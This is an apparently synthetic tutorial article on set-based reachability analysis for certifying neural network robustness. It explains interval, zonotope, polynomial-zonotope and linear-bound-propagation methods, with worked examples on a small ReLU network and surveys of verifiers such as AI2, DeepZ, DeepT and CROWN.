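# Set-based reachability analysis for certifying neural network robustness

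## What does it mean to certify that a classifier's answer cannot change?

Set-based reachability analysis is a method for proving that a neural network gives the same answer for every input in a region. A program takes a set of inputs, usually everything within a small distance of a given input, and computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from them. If all the outputs in that set correspond to the same prediction, then the network makes that prediction for every input in the region, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested. Researchers call such a proof a certificate.

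Certificates are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel is changed to green. They concede that the example is somewhat artificial, but add that some modern cars have misread traffic signs. Testing can find such failures but cannot rule them out, because no set of tests covers every input.

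### The network and its margins

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, for example a picture of a handwritten digit to one of the ten digits. The input is a list of numbers (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel), and each number is a feature. In a feedforward network these numbers pass through a series of layers, always forwards and never in a loop. A layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, its bias. Call that sum h. In the hidden layers, those between the input and the output, the neuron then applies an activation function to h. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero:

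ReLU(h) = max(0, h)

Training sets the weights and biases. After that, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so one can prove theorems about it. Without the activation functions, the layers would collapse into a single linear formula and the proofs would be easy. Most of the difficulty comes from the bends that the ReLUs put in the function.

Networks for images usually also have convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights slides across the picture. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) rewrite such a layer as an ordinary one whose weight matrix repeats the same few numbers in many places, so a method that handles ordinary layers also works on convolutional ones.

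The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. (Many networks then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. This keeps them in the same order, so a proof about the prediction can ignore it.) Whether the prediction changes depends on the margins, each of which is the logit of the original class minus the logit of one other class. A margin is positive when the original class has the higher logit of the two. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the prediction stays the same as long as all nine are positive.

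A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and three classes (A, B and C) is small enough to work through by hand. Its hidden layer is the same as the first layer of a worked example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang.

| Quantity | Formula | Value at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | ReLU(x1 + x2) | 1.5 |
| r2 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.5 |
| Logit A | r1 + r2 | 2.0 |
| Logit B | 2·r2 | 1.0 |
| Logit C | 0.5·r1 + r2 + 0.05 | 1.30 |

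At (1, 0.5) the prediction is therefore A. Its margin is 1.0 over B and 0.70 over C, which makes C the runner-up.

### Which changes count

A certificate covers a specific set of inputs, called the input region. The region must be limited because a large enough change turns a picture of one digit into a picture of another. It usually contains every input within a distance ε of the given one, so its shape depends on how one measures distance. Under the L∞ distance, each feature can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the region is a box. For the example network at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, the box is the square in which x1 runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.6. Under the ordinary Euclidean distance, L2, the region is a ball, and a large change in one feature leaves less room for changes in the rest.

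In some regions, only certain features vary. Gehr and colleagues study brightening, in which a pixel whose brightness is at least 1 − δ may take any value from its current one up to 1, while darker pixels stay the same. For example, if an image has three pixels, (0.6, 0.85, 0.9), and δ is 0.2, the first pixel stays at 0.6, the second ranges over [0.85, 1] and the third over [0.9, 1]. For a real picture, even a restricted region like this contains too many images to check one by one. In one image of an 8, with δ = 0.085, 84 pixels can vary, which allows more than 10^1154 different brightened versions in standard 64-bit numbers.

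The value of a proof also depends on the region it covers. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, adds one particular noise pattern, multiplied by ε, to an image. Gehr and colleagues proved that this attack fails at every ε from 0 to 0.3 for a picture of a 0 and a network trained with a defence against attacks. The images this proof covers lie along a single line, but the box with ε = 0.3 around the same picture contains vastly more images that it does not cover.

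With the region fixed, one can state the property exactly. A network f is locally robust at an input x with label y if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the class with the highest logit in f(x′) is y.

Local robustness concerns the region around one input, while global robustness concerns the whole input space. Definitions of local robustness differ slightly. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define y as the true label, so a network that gives the same wrong label throughout the region fails. Gehr and colleagues typically check only that the label stays the same throughout the region, so such a network passes.

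### Reachable sets and enclosures

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, define the reachable set of a network F over an input region X as the set of all its outputs from that region:

Y = { F(x) : x in X }

For the example network with ε = 0.1, x1 + x2 stays between 1.3 and 1.7 over the square, and x1 − x2 stays between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are always positive, so both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged. The margin of A over B is r1 − r2, which equals 2·x2 and lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The margin of A over C is 0.5·r1 − 0.05 and lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Neither margin can reach zero, so this calculation is a complete certificate that the prediction is A everywhere in the square.

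The exact computation was easy because no ReLU changed its behaviour within the region. In a larger region or network, many do, and each one that does may split the region into parts with different formulas. Xiang and colleagues call the exact reachable set "extremely difficult" to compute. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using a network verifier for control systems, describes the exact computation as intractable in general when a network controls a nonlinear system.

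A verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a network over an input region, therefore usually works with an enclosure, also called an over-approximation. This is a simpler set, such as a box, that is sure to contain the reachable set and may contain other points too. The verifier then checks whether the enclosure lies entirely inside the set of permitted outputs. For local robustness, that set consists of all the logit vectors in which the original class has the highest value. If the enclosure lies inside the permitted set, so does the reachable set, and the property holds. Xiang and colleagues prove this in one line.

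*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the standard form of the same test in terms of margins. This form encodes the desired answer as a single number f(x) that is positive when the classification is correct, and the verifier checks that the minimum of f over the region is positive. The verifier does not have to find that minimum, because a provable lower bound above zero is enough.

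### Proved, refuted, unknown

When the test succeeds, the verdict is "proved". The verdict is "refuted" if even one input in the region, called a counterexample, gets a different prediction. For instance, the point (0, 0) refutes the claim that the example network predicts A for every input within ε = 1 of (1, 0.5). It lies in that region, both ReLUs output zero there, and the logits are A = 0, B = 0 and C = 0.05, so the network predicts C. Anyone can check this by running the network once, without trusting the program that found the point.

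The third verdict, "unknown", arises when the enclosure extends beyond the permitted set and no counterexample has been found. The points outside the permitted set may be real outputs of the network, or the enclosure may contain them only because it is too loose. Gehr and colleagues give an example of the second case. They take four inputs, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a function whose first output is 2·x1 − x2. The property to prove is that this output never falls below −2. It holds, since the lowest value over the four inputs is −1. But the smallest axis-aligned rectangle around the four inputs also contains the point (0, 3), where the output is −3. An analysis that starts from the rectangle therefore cannot prove the property, while one that starts from a tighter shape around the same inputs can.

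A failed proof does not show that a network is fragile, because the network may be stable and the enclosure too loose to prove it. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) use the term "false alarm" for a correct program that an analysis reports as incorrect. Reading "unknown" as "unsafe" when the network is stable is the same error.

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier's answer cannot change, because an attack searches for a counterexample and can check only finitely many points. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that such searches are effective at finding bugs but offer no guarantee. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, exclude attacks from their list of certification techniques on similar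 grounds. If a strong attack finds nothing after a long search, most people would reasonably become more confident in the network, but the search may still have missed an input that changes the answer.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every property it is asked about. Everyone in the field requires soundness, at least on paper, because a certificate from an unsound verifier guarantees nothing. Completeness is optional, because exact answers can take far more computation than enclosures. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A good incomplete verifier is one whose enclosures are often tight enough to prove the properties that are true. The distinction between complete and incomplete verifiers is somewhat less sharp in practice, since a complete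 verifier that runs out of time also leaves its user without an answer.

### Where the idea comes from

Both halves of the method came from outside neural network research. In *Abstract interpretation*, Cousot and Cousot (1977) set out a general theory for analysing computer programs without running them on actual values. The analyst replaces each value with a description of many possible values, such as an interval, and works out what every instruction does to that description. The descriptions may include values that cannot occur (if a variable can only be 3 or 5, its interval also contains 4), but they never leave out a value that can. Urban and Miné report that the analyser Astrée, which applies this theory, checks aircraft control software of up to a few million lines for run-time errors.

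The other half comes from the study of systems that change over time. According to *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021), researchers began in the early 1980s to verify discrete systems such as digital hardware by computing all the states those systems could reach, and increasingly extended the approach to continuous systems in the 1990s. A typical task is to show that a controller keeps a machine out of a dangerous state whatever disturbances occur. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Maler, 2014) explains the technique as simulation with sets, in which the program computes at each step all the states that any trajectory could have reached, instead of following one trajectory at a time. One such run takes much more computation than an ordinary simulation, but it can cover infinitely many trajectories.

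People applied these ideas to networks as early as 1994, though on a very small scale. Sebastian Thrun (1994) propagated intervals through networks to extract readable if-then rules from them. De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009), in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, used intervals to find a network's best outputs with guaranteed bounds. Urban and Miné credit the first formal verification of a network to Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). The network in its case study had three hidden neurons, and making the analysis ten times more precise made the problem a hundred times larger. Xiang and colleagues (2017) cut the input region into small cells and bounded how far the output could move within each. This suits a robot arm with two joints, but for a digit image of 784 pixels, halving the range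 of every pixel would give 2^784 cells.

AI2, Gehr and colleagues' 2018 analyser, applied the Cousots' framework to networks of a more realistic size. It proved robustness properties of convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons, a type of network that no earlier sound analyser could handle. On fully connected networks with 1,200 neurons or more, it took minutes, while Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, took hours. AI2 proved substantially more properties with zonotopes, which are slanted, many-sided sets, than with plain boxes.

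## How do boxes and zonotopes carry a region of inputs through a network?

A verifier that works with enclosures goes through the network layer by layer. It encloses the possible outputs of the first layer, uses that enclosure as the input set for the second layer, and repeats this until it reaches the logits. All the enclosures come from one family of shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes. Boxes take the least time and memory. Zonotopes take more, but they contain information about how different neurons depend on the same inputs.

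### One layer at a time

Abstract interpretation has names for the two ingredients. An abstract domain is a family of sets that a computer can store compactly (a box, for instance, takes two numbers per neuron). An abstract transformer is a rule for one operation of the network, such as a ReLU, that turns a set from the family into another set from the family. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, write γ(S) for all the points that a stored description S stands for. In this notation, a transformer f# for an operation f is sound if

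for every point s in γ(S), f(s) lies in γ(f#(S)).

The new set must contain everything that f can produce from the old one, and it may contain more.

If the rule for each layer is sound, the rules together give a sound enclosure for the whole network. Let S0 be a set that contains the input region, and take any input x in that region. Because the first layer's rule is sound, that layer's output for x lies in the next set, S1. The second layer's rule is sound for every point in S1, so the second layer's output for x lies in S2. Repeating this for every layer puts the network's output for x in the last set. Since x was any point in the region, the last set contains the whole reachable set.

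This makes verifiers modular. Someone who proves a rule sound for each type of layer can combine the rules for any network built from those layers. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) extends the method to the errors that arise when a network stores its numbers with fewer bits.

Yang and colleagues point out that even if each rule is tight, meaning it returns the smallest set the domain allows, the rules together often do not return the smallest set for the whole sequence. Intervals are a clear example.

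### Intervals

In the interval domain, the verifier stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so the set is a box. Suppose a neuron computes h = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b, and each xi lies between li and ui. The sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight is at its upper bound:

lower bound of h = b + (sum of wi·li over positive wi) + (sum of wi·ui over negative wi)

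Swapping the l's and u's gives the upper bound. The rule for the activation is even simpler, because ReLU never decreases:

ReLU([l, u]) = [max(0, l), max(0, u)]

The computation needed is of the same order as running the network on a couple of ordinary inputs. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) gives it as on the order of L·p² for L layers of p neurons.

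For the example network at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.3, the calculation for the margin of A over B, which is r1 − r2, goes as follows:

- x1 lies in [0.7, 1.3] and x2 in [0.2, 0.8].
- x1 + x2 lies in [0.9, 2.1], so r1 does too.
- x1 − x2 lies in [0.7 − 0.8, 1.3 − 0.2] = [−0.1, 1.1], so r2 lies in [0, 1.1].
- r1 − r2 lies in [0.9 − 1.1, 2.1 − 0] = [−0.2, 2.1].

The lower bound is negative, so the verdict is "unknown", even though the actual margin is always at least 0.4. When x1 is at least x2, the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.4. When x1 is smaller than x2, r2 is zero and the margin equals r1, which is at least 0.9.

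The bound of −0.2 comes from combining r1 = 0.9 with r2 = 1.1. No input produces both values, because r1 = 0.9 requires x1 = 0.7 and r2 = 1.1 requires x1 = 1.3. The box still contains the combination because it records only the range of each neuron, not which values occur together.

This kind of loss can occur without ReLUs. Yang and colleagues take two inputs in [0, 1], compute y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, and then add y1 and y2. The sum is 2·x1, which lies in [0, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 3]. In a deep network, this happens at every layer, and each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

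The order of the arithmetic also matters. If the verifier had bounded the logits A = r1 + r2 and B = 2·r2 separately and then subtracted, its lower bound on A − B would have been 0.9 − 2.2 = −1.3. Merging the subtraction into the last layer, as the calculation above did, gives a tighter bound.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to carry formulas along with the ranges. As long as a ReLU is stable, its output is a known linear formula in earlier variables, so matching terms can cancel. At an unstable ReLU, the program replaces the formula with a new variable and keeps only that variable's range. This doesn't improve the bound on the example network at ε = 0.3, because r2 becomes a new variable in [0, 1.1] and the lower bound is again 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2. To get a tighter bound, the verifier has to preserve some of the connection between r2 and the inputs through the unstable ReLU.

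### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes all the neurons of a layer with the same list of noise symbols e1, …, em, each of which can take any value in [−1, 1]:

x = c + g1·e1 + … + gm·em

Here x, the centre c and the generators g1, …, gm are vectors with one entry per neuron. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives a geometrical picture: start at the centre and move along each generator, forwards or backwards, by up to its full length. The resulting shape is convex and symmetric about its centre. A box is the special case in which each noise symbol affects only one neuron, so the input region of the example is already a zonotope:

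x1 = 1 + 0.3·e1

x2 = 0.5 + 0.3·e2

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) explains that a neuron's lower bound comes from setting each noise symbol to −1 if its coefficient is positive and to 1 if it is negative. The neuron's range is therefore its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

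Affine layers, which multiply by a weight matrix W and add a bias vector b, lose nothing:

W·(c + g1·e1 + … + gm·em) + b = (W·c + b) + (W·g1)·e1 + … + (W·gm)·em

The right-hand side is also a zonotope, and any values of the noise symbols give the same point on both sides. In Yang and colleagues' small example, y1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 and y2 = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2. Their sum is 1 + e1, which has the correct range [0, 2].

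*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces the zonotope domain to Girard's 2005 work on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Gehr and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018 with AI2. DeepZ, a verifier with a tighter rule for ReLUs, followed later that year.

### The DeepZ rule for an unstable ReLU

A stable ReLU needs no approximation. If the lower bound l of its input h is at least zero, the output is h, and if the upper bound u is at most zero, the output is 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the graph bends at zero, and no zonotope can represent it exactly. DeepZ instead encloses the graph between two parallel lines.

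Choose a slope λ between 0 and 1 and look at the gap ReLU(h) − λ·h. For negative h the gap is −λ·h, which shrinks from −λ·l at the left end to 0 at h = 0. For positive h it is (1 − λ)·h, which grows from 0 to (1 − λ)·u at the right end. The gap therefore always lies between 0 and the larger of −λ·l and (1 − λ)·u. A steeper slope makes −λ·l larger and (1 − λ)·u smaller, so the band between the lines is narrowest when they are equal:

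−λ·l = (1 − λ)·u, and so λ = u/(u − l)

With this slope the gap lies in [0, −λ·l]. That interval is its midpoint, −λ·l/2, plus or minus the same amount, and a new noise symbol can represent the "plus or minus":

ReLU(h) is enclosed by λ·h + μ + μ·e_new, where μ = −λ·l/2

Since h is a sum of noise symbols, all the old symbols remain in the result, scaled by λ, which preserves the connection with the inputs. Other slopes between 0 and 1 are also sound if μ changes to match, but Müller and colleagues use this slope by default because it gives the band the smallest area.

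For the example network at ε = 0.3, the steps are:

- x1 + x2 = 1.5 + 0.3·e1 + 0.3·e2, with range [0.9, 2.1]. The ReLU is stable, so r1 is the same expression.
- x1 − x2 = 0.5 + 0.3·e1 − 0.3·e2, with range [−0.1, 1.1]. The ReLU is unstable.
- λ = 1.1/1.2 ≈ 0.9167 and μ = 0.9167 × 0.1/2 ≈ 0.0458.
- r2 = 0.5042 + 0.275·e1 − 0.275·e2 + 0.0458·e3.
- r1 − r2 = 0.9958 + 0.025·e1 + 0.575·e2 − 0.0458·e3.
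- The lower bound is 0.9958 − 0.025 − 0.575 − 0.0458 = 0.35.

The bound is positive, so A scores higher than B everywhere in the square. A also scores higher than C, since its margin over C is 0.5·r1 − 0.05, which interval bounds alone show is at least 0.40. The improvement comes almost entirely from e1, because r1 and r2 both rise with x1 and the subtraction cancels nearly all of that shared change.

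| Method | Range of r2 | Range of r1 − r2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 1.1] | [−0.2, 2.1] |
| Zonotope | [−0.09, 1.1] | [0.35, 1.64] |
| Exact | [0, 1.1] | [0.4, 1.6] |

The remaining error of 0.05 arises at the input (0.7, 0.2), where the zonotope reaches its minimum (e1 = −1, e2 = −1, e3 = 1). The true value of r2 there is 0.5, but the upper line of the band is at 0.55.

The zonotope's range for r2 alone is slightly looser than the interval range, because the lower line of the band passes below zero for negative h and so includes negative values that no ReLU can produce. A zonotope therefore doesn't always give tighter bounds than a box, but a verifier can compute both and use the tighter bound for each neuron.

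### Too many noise symbols

Every unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol that every later layer must process. A network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons could end up with 3,784 noise symbols. In a network with L layers of p neurons, multiplying one generator by a weight matrix takes about p² operations. The number of generators grows with each layer, so the total is of the order of L²·p³ operations according to Müller and colleagues, compared with L·p² for boxes.

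Verifiers therefore replace the zonotope from time to time with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. *RAZeR* (2026), a paper on such reductions, describes two common methods, boxing and absorption. In boxing, the program picks some generators, adds up their absolute entries for each neuron, and replaces them with an axis-aligned box, which needs only one noise symbol per neuron. In absorption, the program stretches the remaining generators until they cover the ones it removes. Müller and colleagues' version of absorption finds the main directions of the generators with principal component analysis, writes each old generator as a combination of these directions, and adds up the absolute values of the coefficients to get the length of each new generator.

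How much precision a reduction loses depends on what the network does next. In the example, the generators of e1 and e2 after the hidden layer are (0.3, 0.275) and (0.3, −0.275), which have the same length. Boxing the generator of e2 replaces it with (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.275), and the lower bound on r1 − r2 stays at 0.35. Boxing the generator of e1 instead lowers the bound to −0.2, and the proof fails, because r1 and r2 no longer share e1, whose terms mostly cancelled in the subtraction. Boxing a single generator saves nothing, but it is useful when it replaces hundreds at once. *RAZeR* gives this sort of reason for taking later steps into account when choosing a reduction, and its method balances boxing against absorption at every step.

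In practice, a capped zonotope's advantage over a box varies with the network. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) compared the two on models that read a text token by token and update an internal state. The experiment changed the embedding of one token, a vector of 64 numbers, and measured the radius, the largest change for which the verifier could still prove its property. The further the token was from the end of the text, the more steps the set had to pass through. On two gated recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, the box's radius shrank sharply with distance. The zonotope's radius also shrank. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, it was at least a tenth of the radius for an adjacent token on none of the GRU documents and on 24% of the LSTM ones.

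The box did not collapse on two models whose state update acts on each coordinate separately, with nonnegative factors. Such an update mixes the coordinates little, so the box loses few correlations. For one of these models, Mamba, a zonotope capped at 256 noise symbols reached at least 99% of the box's radius on every document. For the other, at distance 512, it did so on only 54% of the documents, and the box, which takes less compute, gave a larger radius on the rest. With a cap of 2,048 symbols, one zonotope evaluation on the GRU took 0.09 seconds at distance 16 and 8.3 seconds at distance 1,024.

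Depth can similarly make zonotopes too loose to be useful. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) passes a zonotope through the same network repeatedly, as when a network predicts the next state of a physical system. With three layers, the paper's measure of looseness rose from 1.3 to only 4.3 in 33 steps. With eight layers, the median size of the enclosure passed a million after eleven steps and reached 2.9 × 10^37 after thirty. The paper also examined whether reducing the zonotopes caused this growth. The median step at which the enclosure became more than 100 times larger than the sampled reachable set did not change, which suggests that most of the error came from the activation functions.

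### Hybrid zonotopes and networks without a fixed depth

A hybrid zonotope is the sum of a zonotope and a box. The box part holds one number per neuron, and new ReLU errors can go there, so a ReLU layer adds no generators. If the box part is b, the DeepZ rule simply turns it into λ·b + μ. The trouble comes at the next affine layer, which mixes the neurons. Müller and colleagues convert the box errors into ordinary noise symbols at that point, and the number of generators grows after all unless a reduction follows. (In control theory, "hybrid zonotope" usually means something different: a zonotope in which some noise symbols can only be −1 or 1, which allows it to describe several separate pieces.)

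Müller and colleagues needed such sets for monotone operator deep equilibrium models, or monDEQs. A monDEQ applies one layer repeatedly until its state stops changing, and computes its output from that final state, the fixpoint. A verifier has to enclose the fixpoints of all inputs in the region, but the number of repetitions this takes is not known in advance. Müller and colleagues prove that it is enough to repeat the abstract layer until the new set lies inside the previous one. From then on the real iteration cannot leave the set, and because it converges, the set contains the fixpoints. Further repetitions tighten the enclosure.

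This requires a test of whether one zonotope lies inside another. The exact test is co-NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist, and known approximations that take time of order p⁶ become impractical above roughly 50 dimensions. Müller and colleagues' CH-Zonotope allows a faster test by requiring the zonotope part of the outer set to have exactly as many generators as dimensions, and those generators to form an invertible matrix. The test expresses every generator of the inner set in terms of the outer ones, adds up the absolute values of the coefficients for each outer generator, and checks that no total exceeds 1. The full version also accounts for the box parts and for centres that differ. The test takes time of order p³ and never reports a false containment, though it can miss a true one.

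The new method certifies the prediction of a toy monDEQ with two inputs over a region of ±0.05 around (0.2, 0.5). The standard treatment of loops fails to do so because it merges the sets from successive iterations, and the resulting output interval includes zero. On larger monDEQs, Müller and colleagues' verifier Craft ran about a hundred times faster than earlier verifiers, handled models about ten times larger, and reached certified accuracies 25% higher.

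### Smooth activations and polynomial zonotopes

Networks with sigmoid, tanh or GELU activations need a more general version of the DeepZ rule. The verifier again chooses a slope λ and finds the smallest and largest values of the activation minus λ·h over [l, u]. For a smooth activation, these occur at the ends of the interval or where the activation's slope equals λ. The midpoint of the two values becomes the offset, and half their difference becomes the coefficient of the new noise symbol.

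For the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−h)), with h between −1 and 1, the line through the two end points has slope 0.231, and the enclosure is 0.5 + 0.231·h plus or minus 0.007. A ReLU over the same range has an error term of 0.25, so smooth functions are easier to enclose over a short range. But they are curved everywhere, so every neuron adds a noise symbol, whereas a stable ReLU adds none.

A straight band fits a curve badly over a wide range, whatever its slope. Polynomial zonotopes allow powers and products of noise symbols, such as e1² or e1·e2, so they can describe curved sets. For example, the pair x = e1, y = e1² describes a piece of a parabola exactly, while any ordinary zonotope around it also contains points off the curve. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are also polynomial zonotopes, so polynomial operations are exact. For a non-polynomial function such as the sigmoid,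 the verifier substitutes a polynomial and adds a rigorous bound on the error.

The usual substitute for a nonlinear function is a Taylor polynomial. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows why this becomes inaccurate for wide sets. A Taylor polynomial matches the function at one point, and raising the degree improves the approximation only within a certain distance of that point. This distance is how far away the nearest point in the complex plane is where the function becomes infinite. For a sigmoid gate, it shrinks as the gate gets steeper. A Chebyshev expansion approximates the function over the whole interval and has no such limit. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1] at degree 10, Xie and Alanwar's Taylor enclosure was 30 million times wider than the true range, and their Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times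 wider.

The gain depends on the function. In 280 paired runs on polynomial systems, the two methods gave identical results because polynomials need no approximation. On a classifier whose classes form a spiral, switching to Chebyshev polynomials certified five to seven percentage points more of the input plane. Xie and Alanwar also certified a network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, against brightness and contrast changes for which interval arithmetic certified nothing. Those changes affect all 784 pixels, but two numbers control them, so the region is far smaller than a box around the image.

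### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, multiply together quantities that both depend on the input, which none of the rules so far covers. In an attention layer, each token gets a score for every other token, computed as the inner product of two input-dependent vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted sum of further vectors that also depend on the input. Multiplying two zonotopes creates products of noise symbols, which doesn't happen in ordinary layers because their weights are fixed numbers.

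Suppose one factor is 1 + 0.1·e1 and the other is 2 + 0.2·e1. Their product is

2 + 0.4·e1 + 0.02·e1²

An ordinary zonotope does not allow the last term. Since e1² lies between 0 and 1, the verifier can replace 0.02·e1² with 0.01 + 0.01·e_new, which gives 2.01 + 0.4·e1 + 0.01·e_new. A product of two different noise symbols lies between −1 and 1, so a new symbol can replace it too. Each replacement loses little precision, but an inner product in a real model adds up hundreds of these losses, and thousands of noise symbols form millions of pairs.

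*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presented DeepT, an early success in using zonotopes for transformers. DeepT has rules for the inner product and softmax, and its "multi-norm" zonotopes can also represent input regions that are not boxes, such as Euclidean balls. It certified regions with radii 28 times larger on average than earlier methods did.

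Much of the later work tightens the bounds on single steps. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose two kinds of adjustable linear bounds for the inner products. For softmax, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, consider a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score ranges over its own interval. They prove that the sum reaches its extreme value when every score is at an endpoint of its interval. Once the coefficients are sorted, only about as many candidates as there are tokens need checking, so finding the exact answer takes little computation. However, the answer is exact only for a box of scores, which ignores any dependence between them.

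The largest complete language model in this line of work is GPT-2, from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied polynomial zonotopes to its small version, with 124 million parameters and 12 blocks, and to BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with two layers and 4.4 million parameters. For GPT-2, the paper tried to certify that the most likely next token stays the same when the embedded input changes slightly, within a tiny radius of around 0.002. The results are not strict proofs, because some of the bounds come from sampling and a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some of the certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, the paper found no wrong ones among 450 cases, but the share of cases it could certify at radius 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%.

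In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) also compute sound bounds, but verify one layer at a time. They study sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a short list of features that people can label, and bound how far the reconstruction can be from the original when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. The verifier treats the original and the reconstruction as two parallel paths and bounds their difference. Shared noise symbols are well suited to this. For an early layer of GPT-2, the verifier typically proved that no coordinate differs by more than 1. The bounds were worse in later layers, but loose enclosures were not the only cause, since attacks also found larger differences there. The method also worked on single layers of larger models, including the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

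Carrying the synonym region through every layer of GPT-2 is possible in principle, but Ladner and Althoff report that the enclosures often become too loose to be useful. They instead construct a separate region at each layer from sampled activations and hope to link the layers by showing that each block's output set fits inside the next block's region. So far the output sets do not fit. At layer 6, the regions they can verify are about five times too small.

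## What do backward linear bounds and star sets add?

A zonotope encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Linear bound propagation allows the lines to have different slopes, which fits the graph more closely. It also works backward from the margin, replacing neurons with formulas in terms of earlier neurons until only the inputs are left. Star sets can represent the reachable set of a ReLU network exactly, but the number of pieces needed can grow exponentially.

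### Two lines per neuron

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) present the best-known forms of linear bound propagation, CROWN and DeepPoly respectively. Both methods give each neuron a lower and an upper bound, each a linear function of earlier neurons. For an affine layer or a stable ReLU, the two bounds are the same, so these steps add no error.

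For an unstable ReLU whose input h lies in [l, u], the upper function is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(h) ≤ u·(h − l)/(u − l)

No other line above the graph is lower anywhere on the interval, so only the lower line has to be chosen. Any line a·h with a slope a between 0 and 1 is a sound lower bound. DeepPoly and CROWN both use a = 0 or a = 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. The area is 0.5·u·(u − l) with a = 0 and 0.5·(−l)·(u − l) with a = 1, so they use a = 1 when u > −l and a = 0 when u < −l.

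In the example network at ε = 0.3, the input of r2 lies in [−0.1, 1.1]. A lower bound with slope 1 gives a relaxation with an area of 0.06, compared with 0.66 for slope 0 and 0.11 for the parallel band of the DeepZ rule. Choosing the slope by area is only a rule of thumb, since the best slope depends on the property to be proved, and newer verifiers optimise the slope.

One could also keep both lower lines, 0 and h, since the ReLU is above both. Singh and colleagues rule this out because a neuron in the next layer that adds up p unstable ReLUs with positive weights would then have 2^p different lower bounds, one for each way of choosing between the two lines for every ReLU.

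CROWN handles smooth activations in the same way, using tangents and chords as the bounding lines. For example, where the sigmoid curves upwards, the chord lies above the graph and any tangent lies below it.

### Substituting back to the input

To compute a lower bound on a weighted sum of neurons, a verifier replaces each positively weighted neuron with its lower function and each negatively weighted neuron with its upper function. This gives a lower bound in terms of earlier neurons. The verifier collects the terms and repeats the step, layer by layer, until the formula contains only inputs. For an upper bound, it swaps the two functions.

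For the margin of A over B in the example network at ε = 0.3, the steps are:

- The margin is r1 − r2, and r1 is stable, so r1 = x1 + x2.
- The weight of r2 is −1, so the verifier needs its upper line: r2 ≤ 0.9167·(x1 − x2) + 0.0917.
- Substituting gives r1 − r2 ≥ 0.0833·x1 + 1.9167·x2 − 0.0917.
- Both weights are positive, so the minimum over the square is at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, where the formula equals 0.35.

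If the verifier had substituted numerical ranges for r1 and r2 immediately, it would have computed the interval bound of −0.2 again.

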